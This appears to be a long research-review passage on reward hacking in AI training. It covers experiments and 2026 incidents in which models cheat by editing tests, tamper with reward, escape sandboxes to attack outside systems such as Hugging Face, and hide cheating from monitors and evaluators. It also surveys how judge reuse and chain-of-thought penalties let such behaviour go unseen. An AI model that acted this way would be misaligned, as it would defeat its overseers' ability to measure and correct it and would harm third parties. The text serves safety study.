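The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to hack coding tasks by changing the tests. On short Python problems, this training raised the average gap in favour of the grader on list comprehensions from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer. The documents didn't mention changing tests, so the models had learned something more general than that particular trick. The much smaller effect on Kimi K2.5 is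 consistent with Redwood's impression that this model had picked up hacking less strongly.

#### Limits of the test

The trend over training comes from a single run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short. A later checkpoint might also show a larger gap because it absorbs the documents better. The researchers examined this and several other explanations and found that none accounts for the trend.

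A low score on a new model would be hard to interpret. The researchers had to revise the documents and training settings many times before the test worked reliably, so a low score could mean either that the model does little reward-seeking or that the documents are unsuitable. A more capable model might also notice that someone had implanted a belief and hide its usual preferences.

### Two models that Anthropic trained to cheat

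The contrastive-belief test measures how much a model's behaviour depends on its grader, but not how much harm the model would do for a high score. Anthropic has studied the second question by deliberately training models to cheat.

#### The 2025 experiment

In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been trained as an assistant. The researchers taught it about reward hacking through synthetic documents or prompts, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs. As expected, it learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code, including the code for the experiment. Researchers call this spread from one narrow fault to broader misbehavior *emergent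 misalignment*.

According to the Particle News summary *Anthropic study ties reward hacking to broad misalignment*, ordinary safety training based on human feedback improved the model's behaviour in chats but not in coding and agent tasks.

Later experiments suggest that how much cheating spreads to other misaligned behavior depends on how the model learns to cheat. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result but found only some of the broader misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models trained by reinforcement learning alone learned to cheat without becoming severely misaligned. The results may differ because Anthropic's model had already been trained on documents about reward hacking. It may have learned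 from them that cheating is what a misaligned AI does, and then behaved like one in other respects.

#### Hacker-Opus

In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger experiment in which it trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 real environments where cheating was possible. In each one, either a model had cheated during an actual training run or reviewers had found a way to cheat. Anthropic's normal training also contains such environments, but they make up a much smaller share. When the company reviewed its production environments in April 2026, it flagged just over 10% of them, and some of those had other faults, such as broken tasks.

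The researchers named the trained model Hacker-Opus. To get a high score, it escaped from its isolated environment in simulated security tests and attacked other systems, including some that belonged to outside companies. In one simulation, it described the outside system as real before attacking it. It also tampered with its own reward, tried to get around safety monitoring and gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader.

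The extra training caused the change, because the starting checkpoint never carried out an unauthorised attack in these simulations. Several of Anthropic's public models were also tested, and none misbehaved to the same degree. A language model simulated all the tools, and simulated tools can let actions succeed that would fail on real systems, so the results don't show how many of the attacks would have worked in practice.

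Hacker-Opus behaved very differently when there was no sign of a grader. Astral Codex Ten reports that it did no worse than an ordinary Opus model on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet when encouraged to. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible. They found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current episode. This pattern matches the classic reward-seeker in *Fitness-Seekers* and is narrower than the misbehaviour in the 2025 experiment.

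Astral Codex Ten collects several suggestions for why the harmful behaviour stayed with graded tasks:

- The blogger Nostalgebraist distinguishes reflexes from the pursuit of goals. A reflex, such as a clickbait writing style, appears everywhere because the model doesn't plan it. An elaborate attack appears only where it would help the model reach its goal, and few everyday requests reward one.
- John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, points to the difference between automated graders, which a model can hack, and graders that apply a looser rubric, which it can only flatter. A model may treat people as graders of the looser kind.
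- The model may regard cheating as a legitimate way to get through training, and so have no reason to become generally malicious.

All three are conjectures, though earlier research on models trained to write insecure code gives some support to the last. That training made models broadly malicious, but apparently not when the user said the code was for a security class.

### Does such training explain the attacks of 2026?

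In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents during tests. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during another test. Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments contributed to this behaviour and tested the idea with Hacker-Opus. If that explanation is right, we would expect the agents in the real incidents to have been trying to get a good grade.

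#### What the agents wanted

The best evidence about the agents' motives comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the Hugging Face attack. The investigators analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

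The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a secret code as proof. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the specified way. Many agents concluded that their task was impossible and looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, which OpenAI had not intended, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

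METR had an AI agent label the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave in their reasoning. An attacker could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Attackers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30. METR had no time to check the labels carefully, and the two motives were often hard to separate. The sample came from agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack, so it is weak evidence about the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI started, most of which never joined.

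Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret code for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. They then attacked a real company, largely to find out how to get past this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have received full marks immediately by submitting the codes. This fits the definition of reward-seeking well, because the agents acted on what they believed about the grader rather than on how it really worked.

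The agents knew the attack was outside their assignment and often said so in their reasoning. Some questioned whether it was ethical, but such doubts rarely stopped them. In one case METR describes, an agent recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part.

#### Evidence that doesn't fit

Many agents put their own reward at risk to help others, which an agent that wanted only a high reward on its own task would have had no reason to do. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own attempt so that others could learn how the scorer worked. Many of these agents thought they had already lost their chance of a good score, so they may have felt they had little to lose. Others shared discoveries that could help only agents with different tasks, and a few described this in their reasoning as altruistic. But at least one agent called off an experiment because it judged the risk to its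 own task too high.

These agents may have been pursuing a pass for the whole group, not just for themselves. They may also have been cooperating out of habit. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, though METR's assignment did not include investigating whether that training explained their behaviour.

The situation also encouraged cheating. An agent with an impossible task can pass only by cheating, and many of these agents could run for days. But the simulations with Hacker-Opus suggest that the situation alone was not enough to cause the cheating. In a simulation that recreated parts of the Hugging Face incident, the starting checkpoint did not attack.

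These findings make training on hackable environments a plausible contributor to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's experiment shows that such training can produce similar behaviour in one of its own models, and METR's report shows that the agents cared a great deal about the scorer. Neither shows how OpenAI's research model came to care about the scorer, and METR's assignment excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Applying the contrastive-belief test to checkpoints of that model could help answer this question, but OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated the model and restricted researchers' access to it.

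The explanation fits Anthropic's own incidents less closely. In the three it disclosed in July, the models had been told they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic thinks they may have interpreted signs of a real connection in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. It also blames recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Training that rewards cheating could encourage both faults, but a model that honestly believes it is in a simulation could attack a real system without caring about its grade. Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the only cause of these incidents or of those at other companies.

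### Inoculation prompting

Some environments will contain faults that developers miss, even if they try to remove every opportunity to cheat. *Inoculation prompting* aims to limit what a model learns from cheating. During training, the developer adds a line to the instructions that describes reward hacking as acceptable, and leaves it out when the model is deployed.

In the refund environment, the line might allow the agent to earn the reward in any way it can. If the judge accepts the false claim in Run D, training still reinforces making that claim. But the agent's instructions now allow this, so training no longer reinforces disobedience as well. This is meant to keep the model from deceiving people in other situations.

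The main evidence for inoculation prompting comes from Anthropic's 2025 experiment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists it as one of three measures that worked there, along with preventing the reward hacking and using more varied safety training. Particle News reports that inoculation prompting reduced the final misalignment by roughly 75% to 90%, while the model still hacked more than 99% of the time. The model's interpretation of its cheating therefore seems to affect how far misalignment spreads to other behavior. But inoculation did not make the model do the work properly, so a developer who needs correct code still has to fix the environment.

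Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy. They cite 2026 research by Dubiński and colleagues, which found that common countermeasures can hide misalignment until something in the context triggers it. A model might then pass tests that lack the trigger but misbehave when it appears.

It is also unclear how much inoculation would help with a model like Hacker-Opus, which misbehaved mostly on graded tasks. The 2025 figures measure how far misalignment spread, not how strongly the model's behaviour depended on its grader. Permission to cheat removes the conflict between cheating and the instructions, but the model can still learn to seek whatever earns the highest score. Adding environments designed to teach aligned behaviour addresses the problem more directly, and Anthropic reports that this can substantially reduce both reward hacking and reward-seeking.

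Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests planning for the case where faulty rewards give a model a bad motivation. Developers would try to make that motivation a relatively harmless form of reward-seeking, so that training is less likely to produce something worse, such as a long-term desire for power. Redwood presents the idea as tentative. Its safety would depend on the motivation staying harmless as training continues, and reward-seeking can grow considerably during a single run, as it did across the o3 checkpoints.

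## Using the same score for training and for evaluation

A developer needs to measure whether training has improved an agent or only taught it to get higher scores from the judge. The easiest measure to get is the score that training already produces. But in the earlier refund example, the judge's average score rose during training while true quality fell, so a developer who evaluated that agent with the same judge would report a large improvement.

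### The argument against reuse

1. A judge's score for an attempt equals the attempt's true quality plus the judge's error.
2. Comparing two models by their average scores therefore works only if the judge's average error is about the same for both. A judge that gives every model 5 points too many still ranks them correctly.
3. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, whether they are good or merely overrated. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score has the same effect.
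4. The average error therefore tends to rise, and the same score afterwards overstates quality.

The third step requires errors that training can find and exploit, so reusing a sound programmatic check is much safer than reusing an LLM judge. An improvement in a reused score may still be real, but there is no longer a reason to trust its size. If the training judge's score barely rises on new tasks, the agent has probably not improved much, because the judge's errors mostly inflate the score.

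### Five forms of reuse

A developer can reuse a score in several ways, and fixing one of them may leave the others in place.

| What the developer reuses | What the evaluation then misses | Refund example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | Its consistent mistakes | The judge believes a false claim of credit | A judge with different evidence |
| The rubric | Faults that no criterion covers | No criterion forbids false statements | A new rubric, or a comparison without one |
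| The tasks | Memorised answers | The agent remembers which orders are late | New tasks |
| The evaluation score, to choose a checkpoint | Luck | The winner happened to get easy customers | Scoring the winner again on new tasks |
| The evaluation results, to revise training | Training that fits the test | The developer adds practice tasks like the failed ones | A test that did not guide the revisions |

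Some of this reuse is accidental. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on grading written reports automatically, warns that judgments can become circular when the same language model, or merely a similar prompt, is used on both sides.

Using the evaluation score to revise training is the hardest form of reuse to notice, because the score never enters a weight update. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of a training environment and keeps the one whose model gets caught cheating least often. That model may cheat less, or it may cheat in ways the detector misses. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that this can happen when developers select against the reward hacking they observe.

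### The best of 20 checkpoints

Choosing a checkpoint by its score inflates that score even if the judge has no bias. Suppose a run produces 20 equally good checkpoints, and each score contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.87, so the best checkpoint's score will be too high by

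$$1.87 \times 2 \approx 3.7 \text{ points}$$

on average. With 5 checkpoints, the excess would be 2.3 points, and with 100 it would be 5.0. Noise of 2 points is realistic. It is the standard error of a pass rate near 50% on 625 tasks.

Selection is still worthwhile if the checkpoints really differ. If their true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner's score will exceed the average by about 5.3 points. The share of this lead that is real is, on average,

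$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_E$ are the standard deviations of true quality and noise. Here that share is one half, so the developer gets a checkpoint 2.6 points better than average and reports twice that lead.

The example is somewhat extreme because it assumes independent noise. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and are usually tested on the same tasks, so luck tends to raise or lower their scores together. If the correlation between their errors is 0.75, the excess among the 20 equal checkpoints falls from 3.7 points to 1.9.

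The same thing happens on public leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers from different models. Organisations could test several variants privately and publish only the best. In the paper's simulations, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because it had several submitted variants and the stronger family had only one.

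Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on new tasks removes the excess due to luck, but not the judge's consistent mistakes.

### Held-out tasks with the same judge

In their work on rubrics for scientific questions, Bhattarai and colleagues tested their model on held-out questions but didn't change the judge. They divided about 100,000 questions into 70% for training, 15% for choosing settings and checkpoints, and 15% for the final test, and used GPT-OSS-20B to judge all three parts. The model's score on the final test rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, while a model that had learned from example answers scored 41.8%.

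The scores on training and validation questions rose together, which is good evidence that the model had not simply memorised answers. It doesn't show whether the model had learned to exploit the judge, because a style that GPT-OSS-20B overrates would raise scores on both sets of questions. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge this and had not yet compared the judge's scores with those of people or other judges. They also chose the checkpoint by its held-out rubric score. If the model had begun to exploit the judge, this would have favoured a checkpoint where it did so more.

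The judge played no part in four outside benchmarks, where the trained model also improved:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main (science) | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (harder science) | 24.2% | 32.3% |

These results are evidence that the model improved, but by less than the rubric score suggests, though the two scales aren't directly comparable. The GPQA gains are also hard to interpret because the starting model did no better than guessing on the four-option questions. Training may have taught it some scientific reasoning, or may partly have taught it to finish its answers in the form the test expects.

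### Validation by people

A developer can also ask people to check the evaluation judge. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) did this in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, a study of chatbots that learn to exploit some of their users.

#### The gameable-user experiment

The researchers used GRPO to train 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three environments. In Therapy Talk, the model acts as a life coach for people with problems such as substance abuse. In Action Advice, people ask a general chatbot whether to start doing something harmful. In the third, people ask about politics.

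Half of the simulated users were *gameable*, meaning they gave high ratings to responses that were bad for them or merely agreed with them. One wanted to start smoking to stay thin, and a trained model encouraged her. In Therapy Talk, the policy could recognise gameable users from a description of their character, and in the other two environments it could recognise them from the way they wrote.

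Eshuijs and colleagues used different judges for training and evaluation so that a policy couldn't get a good evaluation by learning to earn high rewards from its training judge. The reward was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's prediction of each user's satisfaction. For evaluation, GPT-4.1-mini scored how far each response encouraged the harmful behaviour or echoed the user's politics. The main measure was the largest difference in this harm score between gameable and other users during training.

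Larger models exploited gameable users less in Therapy Talk, where the rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84. In Action Advice and the political environment, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. When the researchers told the Action Advice model that it was a therapist, the positive correlation disappeared. The results came close to those in Therapy Talk only after the researchers also described the users' character and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit signs of vulnerability but are also better at exploiting subtle ones.

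Someone looking only at the reward would have missed much of this. In Therapy Talk, the reward rose for Qwen models of every size, and the three largest ended with similar rewards but did different amounts of harm. For gameable users in that environment, the harm score explained only about 5% of the variation in reward.

#### What the human check covers

The three researchers rated 150 responses without knowing which model wrote each one or what score the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had given it. The judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with the average rating from two of the researchers, about the same as the third researcher's ranking did. The sample favoured responses from late in training, which makes the check more useful than one on the untrained models, where the harmful behaviour might be too rare to test.

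GPT-4.1-mini underestimated harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, it gave Action Advice responses an average of 2.5, while the raters gave them 3.3. In Therapy Talk, the averages were 1.7 and 2.1. Eshuijs and colleagues point out that a constant error cancels out when they subtract one user group's scores from the other's. However, all but 8 of the 150 responses went to gameable users, so the check can't establish that the error was the same for both groups. It also included only four or five responses per model in each environment, too few to tell whether the judge made larger errors on large models than on small ones, which matters for a result about model size.

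The human check supports using GPT-4.1-mini to judge policies that had never trained on its scores. If a developer used those scores as the reward, new policies could learn to produce responses it scores incorrectly, and the 150 ratings would no longer cover the kinds of responses it had to judge.

Validation also has to test the judge on the kind of decision it will be used for. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 picked the best of four responses only 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice. The same judge might still compare whole models adequately, because averaging over thousands of prompts offsets much of its inaccuracy on individual choices.

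### Judges from other model families

Using an evaluation judge from another developer helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Researchers often express this as an effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine if their errors are independent, but as only one if they always err together.

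Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the main set of 1,000 items, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, and some items were ambiguous, so a few of these shared errors may be defensible readings. But item difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

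Using a judge from a different model family still helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, found that judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within the same family and 0.34 across families.

The best current models may be especially poor checks on one another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each picked the better answer 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For two judges with the same error rate $p$, the chance that one is wrong when the other is wrong is

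$$p + \rho(1-p)$$

With an error rate of 8%, this comes to about 60%. An independent judge with the same accuracy would repeat only 8% of the mistakes.

Hossain and colleagues also tested five smaller open-weight models, which were only 66% accurate on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with the frontier models' errors. A similar calculation suggests that one of these models would repeat about 45% of a frontier judge's mistakes, so it would catch more of them than a second frontier judge would. It would also disagree with about a third of the frontier judge's correct verdicts. A weaker judge could therefore help pick out cases for people to read, but it would be a poor replacement for the frontier judge.

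These experiments measure errors on a fixed set of outputs. Training pushes a policy to exploit one judge's errors, so the later evaluation depends on whether the same exploits also work on the evaluation judge. They sometimes do, as with the policies whose fabricated refusals worked on both their reference judge and GPT-4.1.

In other cases, the result holds when the judge changes. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) rescored its Llama models with two judges that had supplied no training signal. Its method still beat an older one, which still beat the untrained model, on both answer quality and calibration in all eight combinations of judge and benchmark. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), one Llama model both guided a search for better prompts and scored the results. The paper's new method kept its lead when judges from other model families rescored the same outputs. Such checks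 take little effort, and failing one would be strong evidence against a claimed improvement, but passing is weaker evidence for it because the judges may share the relevant error.

Giving a second judge different evidence, such as a query on the shop's database, can make it more independent than choosing one from a different developer does. *DoGMaTiQ* reports that using a different model family and requiring judgments to be grounded in source documents together protected its method in a test for circularity.

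### Why a reward-seeking model can pass

An alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, rewards good behaviour. If a reward-seeking model recognises the test, it has a reason to behave well during it, even when the judge is completely accurate.

The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise either 91% or 13% of the time, depending on what it believed its grader rewarded. If every test item suggested a grader that rewards honesty, the evaluation score would be 91%. If only half of the situations in real use suggested such a grader, the model would keep its promise about 52% of the time. These percentages come from one task and from implanted beliefs, so they only illustrate how an evaluation score could differ from behavior in real use.

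Repeated training on failed tests can make this worse. Developers build *honeypots*, situations that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems to be unobserved. Training a model on the honeypots it fails could teach it to behave well everywhere, but Redwood Research warns that it could also teach the model to recognise honeypots, especially if one process generates all of them and they differ from real use.

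A low rate of misbehaviour can therefore mean either that a model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found cheating and concealment. It took some reassurance from how overt this behaviour was, since it would probably also have noticed more dangerous tendencies. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

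A fall in detected cheating can still count in a model's favour, depending on its cause. It is encouraging if the developer repaired the environments that rewarded cheating, but it is much weaker evidence of improvement if the developer repeatedly revised training until the detector stopped finding anything.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The rule for scoring cheating can also change how capable a model appears. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. The test uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

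METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the evaluation environment or uses methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests, and on another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

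| How METR counts detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the reliable range |

The same attempts therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20. Counting cheating as failure may understate ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can pass, whether honestly or by cheating, which is also what a faulty training environment would reward.

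METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

The standard rule also depends on how much cheating METR detects. If a later model cheated just as often but METR missed more of it, more cheating runs would count as successes, and the time horizon would rise without any gain in ability. A developer could cause this by using detected cheating to guide training. METR adds that its prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

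### Keeping training and evaluation apart

Developers can't completely separate training from evaluation, because they have to learn from failures. But they can keep some evidence out of the process that produces the model. The refund agent's developers could do this as follows.

| Stage | Tasks | Judge | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training orders and customers | An inexpensive LLM judge plus a database check | The training team |
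| Choosing a checkpoint | A second set | A stronger judge from another family, with access to the tool log | The training team |
| Final test | A third set, with new kinds of request | Database checks, and people who read a sample of trajectories | A separate team, which reports only the overall result before release |

#### Judges

A second judge need not add much cost, because evaluation happens far less often than training. Bhattarai and colleagues score 2,048 answers in each training step. Testing 500 answers every 25 steps would add about 1% to the number of judge calls. If the second judge cost 20 times as much per call, it would add about 20% to the cost of judging. Human raters are more expensive: the 450 ratings in the gameable-user study would take 15 hours at two minutes each, and a long agent trajectory takes far more than two minutes to read.

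A developer can also rotate judges between tasks. *CyclicJudge* (2026) assigns them in turn, so each item still needs only one judge call. Differences in the judges' strictness then cancel out, and in the paper's tests this produced more stable rankings of models than other methods with the same budget. Rotation doesn't correct errors that all the judges share.

#### Tasks

Using different questions for training and validation is not enough if the questions share the same answer. AgentTune, the training library by Lyngkhoi and colleagues, groups questions that rely on the same source passage and keeps each group entirely in training or entirely in validation. For refunds, a developer should similarly split customers, orders and unusual kinds of request between the two sets, because a validation case that only changes the names in a training case would test very little.

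AgentTune can also compare an updated model with the old one before deployment, using a test set rebuilt from past successful runs. This can reveal that the new model has lost an ability. But if an earlier judge counted false claims of credit as successes, those runs could enter the test set as examples of good work, so someone has to check the old successes first.

Splitting the tasks makes each score less precise. A pass rate near 50% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points on 1,250 tasks and 2 points on 625. Once the developer uses results from the final test set to change training, those tasks become development tasks, and the next independent test needs new ones.

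#### Access

A software fault can break the separation without anyone noticing. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic accidentally exposed private reasoning to the reward in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. Redwood suggests inspecting random samples of exactly what the judge receives. At a rate of 8%, 100 samples would almost certainly include an affected episode. An earlier fault affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so 100 samples would have had at most a 1% chance of including one. For such rare faults, a developer can automatically change only the part that the judge should not see and check whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that building a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

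Restricting what people see is harder, because failures are hard to fix from an overall score alone, but a training team that reads every failed attempt can adapt training to the test. A practical compromise is to share detailed failures from a development set within the company and keep the final set closed. The separate team should also record how many candidates it tests, because after 20 attempts, even at a closed test, the top candidate may have been selected by luck.

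Outside evaluators are more independent of the developer but often lack access to its internal systems. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post about the test. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It had access to the model's raw chain of thought and to information about internal incidents. Even so, METR says a conventional test before release can't establish whether training is making models better at evading the monitoring system, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

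## When a misbehaviour monitor becomes part of the reward

If a monitor's verdicts affect a model's reward, the model can learn to evade the monitor during training. A *monitor* is a model or probe that looks for misbehaviour in a trajectory. In the refund environment, it could be a language model that reads the agent's record and flags false claims. If the judge still gives full marks to attempts that contain such claims, the developer has to decide what to do with the attempts the monitor flags.

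### Four responses to a flagged attempt

Take a group that consists of Run A, Run B and two attempts that make Run D's false claim, of which the monitor catches only one. The developer can leave the reward alone and use the monitor as an independent check, subtract a penalty of 1 from the flagged attempt, or discard that attempt. The developer can also repair the fault that made false claims pay, here by giving the judge access to the database. GRPO then produces these advantages:

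| Attempt | Reward left alone | Penalty | Discard | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 1.63 |
| Run B | −1.73 | 0.24 | −1.41 | 0.00 |
| False claim, caught | 0.58 | −1.70 | None | −0.82 |
| False claim, missed | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.71 | −0.82 |

The penalty discourages false claims on average, lowering the mean advantage of the two from 0.58 to −0.49. But the missed claim is reinforced as much as the honest success, so training also favours the features that distinguish it from the caught claim. If the monitor catches a share $q$ of false claims and the penalty is $p$, a false claim receives an average reward of $1 - qp$. The policy can avoid the penalty by giving up false claims or by making them in ways that lower $q$, and the developer sees fewer alarms in either case.

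If the developer discards the flagged attempt, training no longer teaches the agent to evade detection, but it also no longer discourages false claims, and the false claim that the monitor missed is still reinforced. Repairing the fault that lets false claims score well lowers the score of both the flagged and the missed claim, but this only works if the developer can find and fix the fault.

Leaving the reward alone makes sense only as a first step, because training then reinforces both false claims. But nothing in the reward favours evading the monitor, so the number of alarms remains a usable measure of cheating. OpenAI now monitors all its frontier reinforcement learning runs and alerts human responders when something looks wrong, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When a model reached the live internet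 through a network fault in September 2026, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack, the system raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay was a favourable test, because OpenAI expanded the system after it knew what the attack looked like.

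An earlier OpenAI project shows how a monitor can guide repairs. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable reasoning model while it trained on coding tasks. The model found two tricks that worked in nearly every environment, ending the program before all the tests had run and skipping tests. A monitor given the model's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts, caught 95% of these cases, compared with 60% for a monitor given only actions and outputs. The team patched each fault, and the rate of cheating fell quickly.

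Even this use of a monitor can influence training. If developers patch only the faults that the monitor reveals, the cheating it misses continues to earn rewards. Baker and colleagues call this a very small evolutionary pressure and found no evidence that it changed their models' reasoning.

### OpenAI's 2025 experiment

Since the monitor worked so well, Baker and colleagues tried adding it to the reward. They used a less advanced agent on the same kind of coding task, in which some tests fail and the agent earns a reward if it makes them all pass. They told the agent not to change the tests but left it able to do so. To measure cheating without relying on the monitor, they counted a solution as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the agent's changes to the tests.

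The monitor was again GPT-4o, but this time it saw only the chain of thought. The researchers trained one agent with the ordinary reward and another that had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor.

The ordinary agent cheated more and more, and stated its intention so openly that halfway through training the monitor caught almost every case. The second agent solved more tasks honestly and cheated less, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and by then the monitor caught almost none of it. Without the separate check on the tests, the researchers would have seen the monitor flag almost nothing and could have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

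The penalty helped at first. Baker and colleagues tested both agents with a filter, which let an agent make up to 32 attempts at a task and kept the first one the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalised agent gave more honest solutions through this filter and cheated no more than the ordinary agent. About a quarter of the way through, cheating among the penalised agent's accepted solutions began to rise quickly, while the ordinary agent's stayed low. By mid-training, however, the monitor often rejected all of the ordinary agent's attempts.

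A developer could keep the benefit by stopping before the change, but knowing when it will come requires a reliable measure of cheating, and a developer who had one would hardly need the monitor. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) therefore recommends against strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought. A company that wants to show users reasoning that complies with its content rules can have a separate model summarise the chain of thought.

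The experiment may make the problem look worse than it would be in practice. The agent cheated by making simple changes to tests, and a monitor that also saw its actions would have been much more likely to catch them. More complicated cheating may also be hard to carry out without reasoning about it openly, though Baker and colleagues expect this to become less of an obstacle as models improve.

### Penalties and screening in three environments

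Baker and colleagues tested one monitor and one form of penalty. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared many combinations of monitor and penalty, with ten runs of each, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with GRPO and without a chain of thought, so their results concern monitors that read a model's answers or internal activity, not its reasoning.

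#### The environments and the monitors

The coding environment is a later version of the one in *Steering RL Training*. In it, the model can replace the function that tests its code. A program earns 3 points for passing and 0.5 for being valid code.

The second environment is a medical chat in which the patient suggests a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. An answer that matches a real physician's scores 1 point, and a wrong answer that agrees with the patient scores 0.5. The model learned to flatter patients even though correct answers scored twice as high.

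In the third environment, the model writes short biographies of famous people, and the reward counts detail twice as heavily as accuracy. During training, the model's detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of its claims supported by a Wikipedia extract fell from 23% to 11%. In all three environments, the cheating appeared without any prompting or preparatory training to encourage it.

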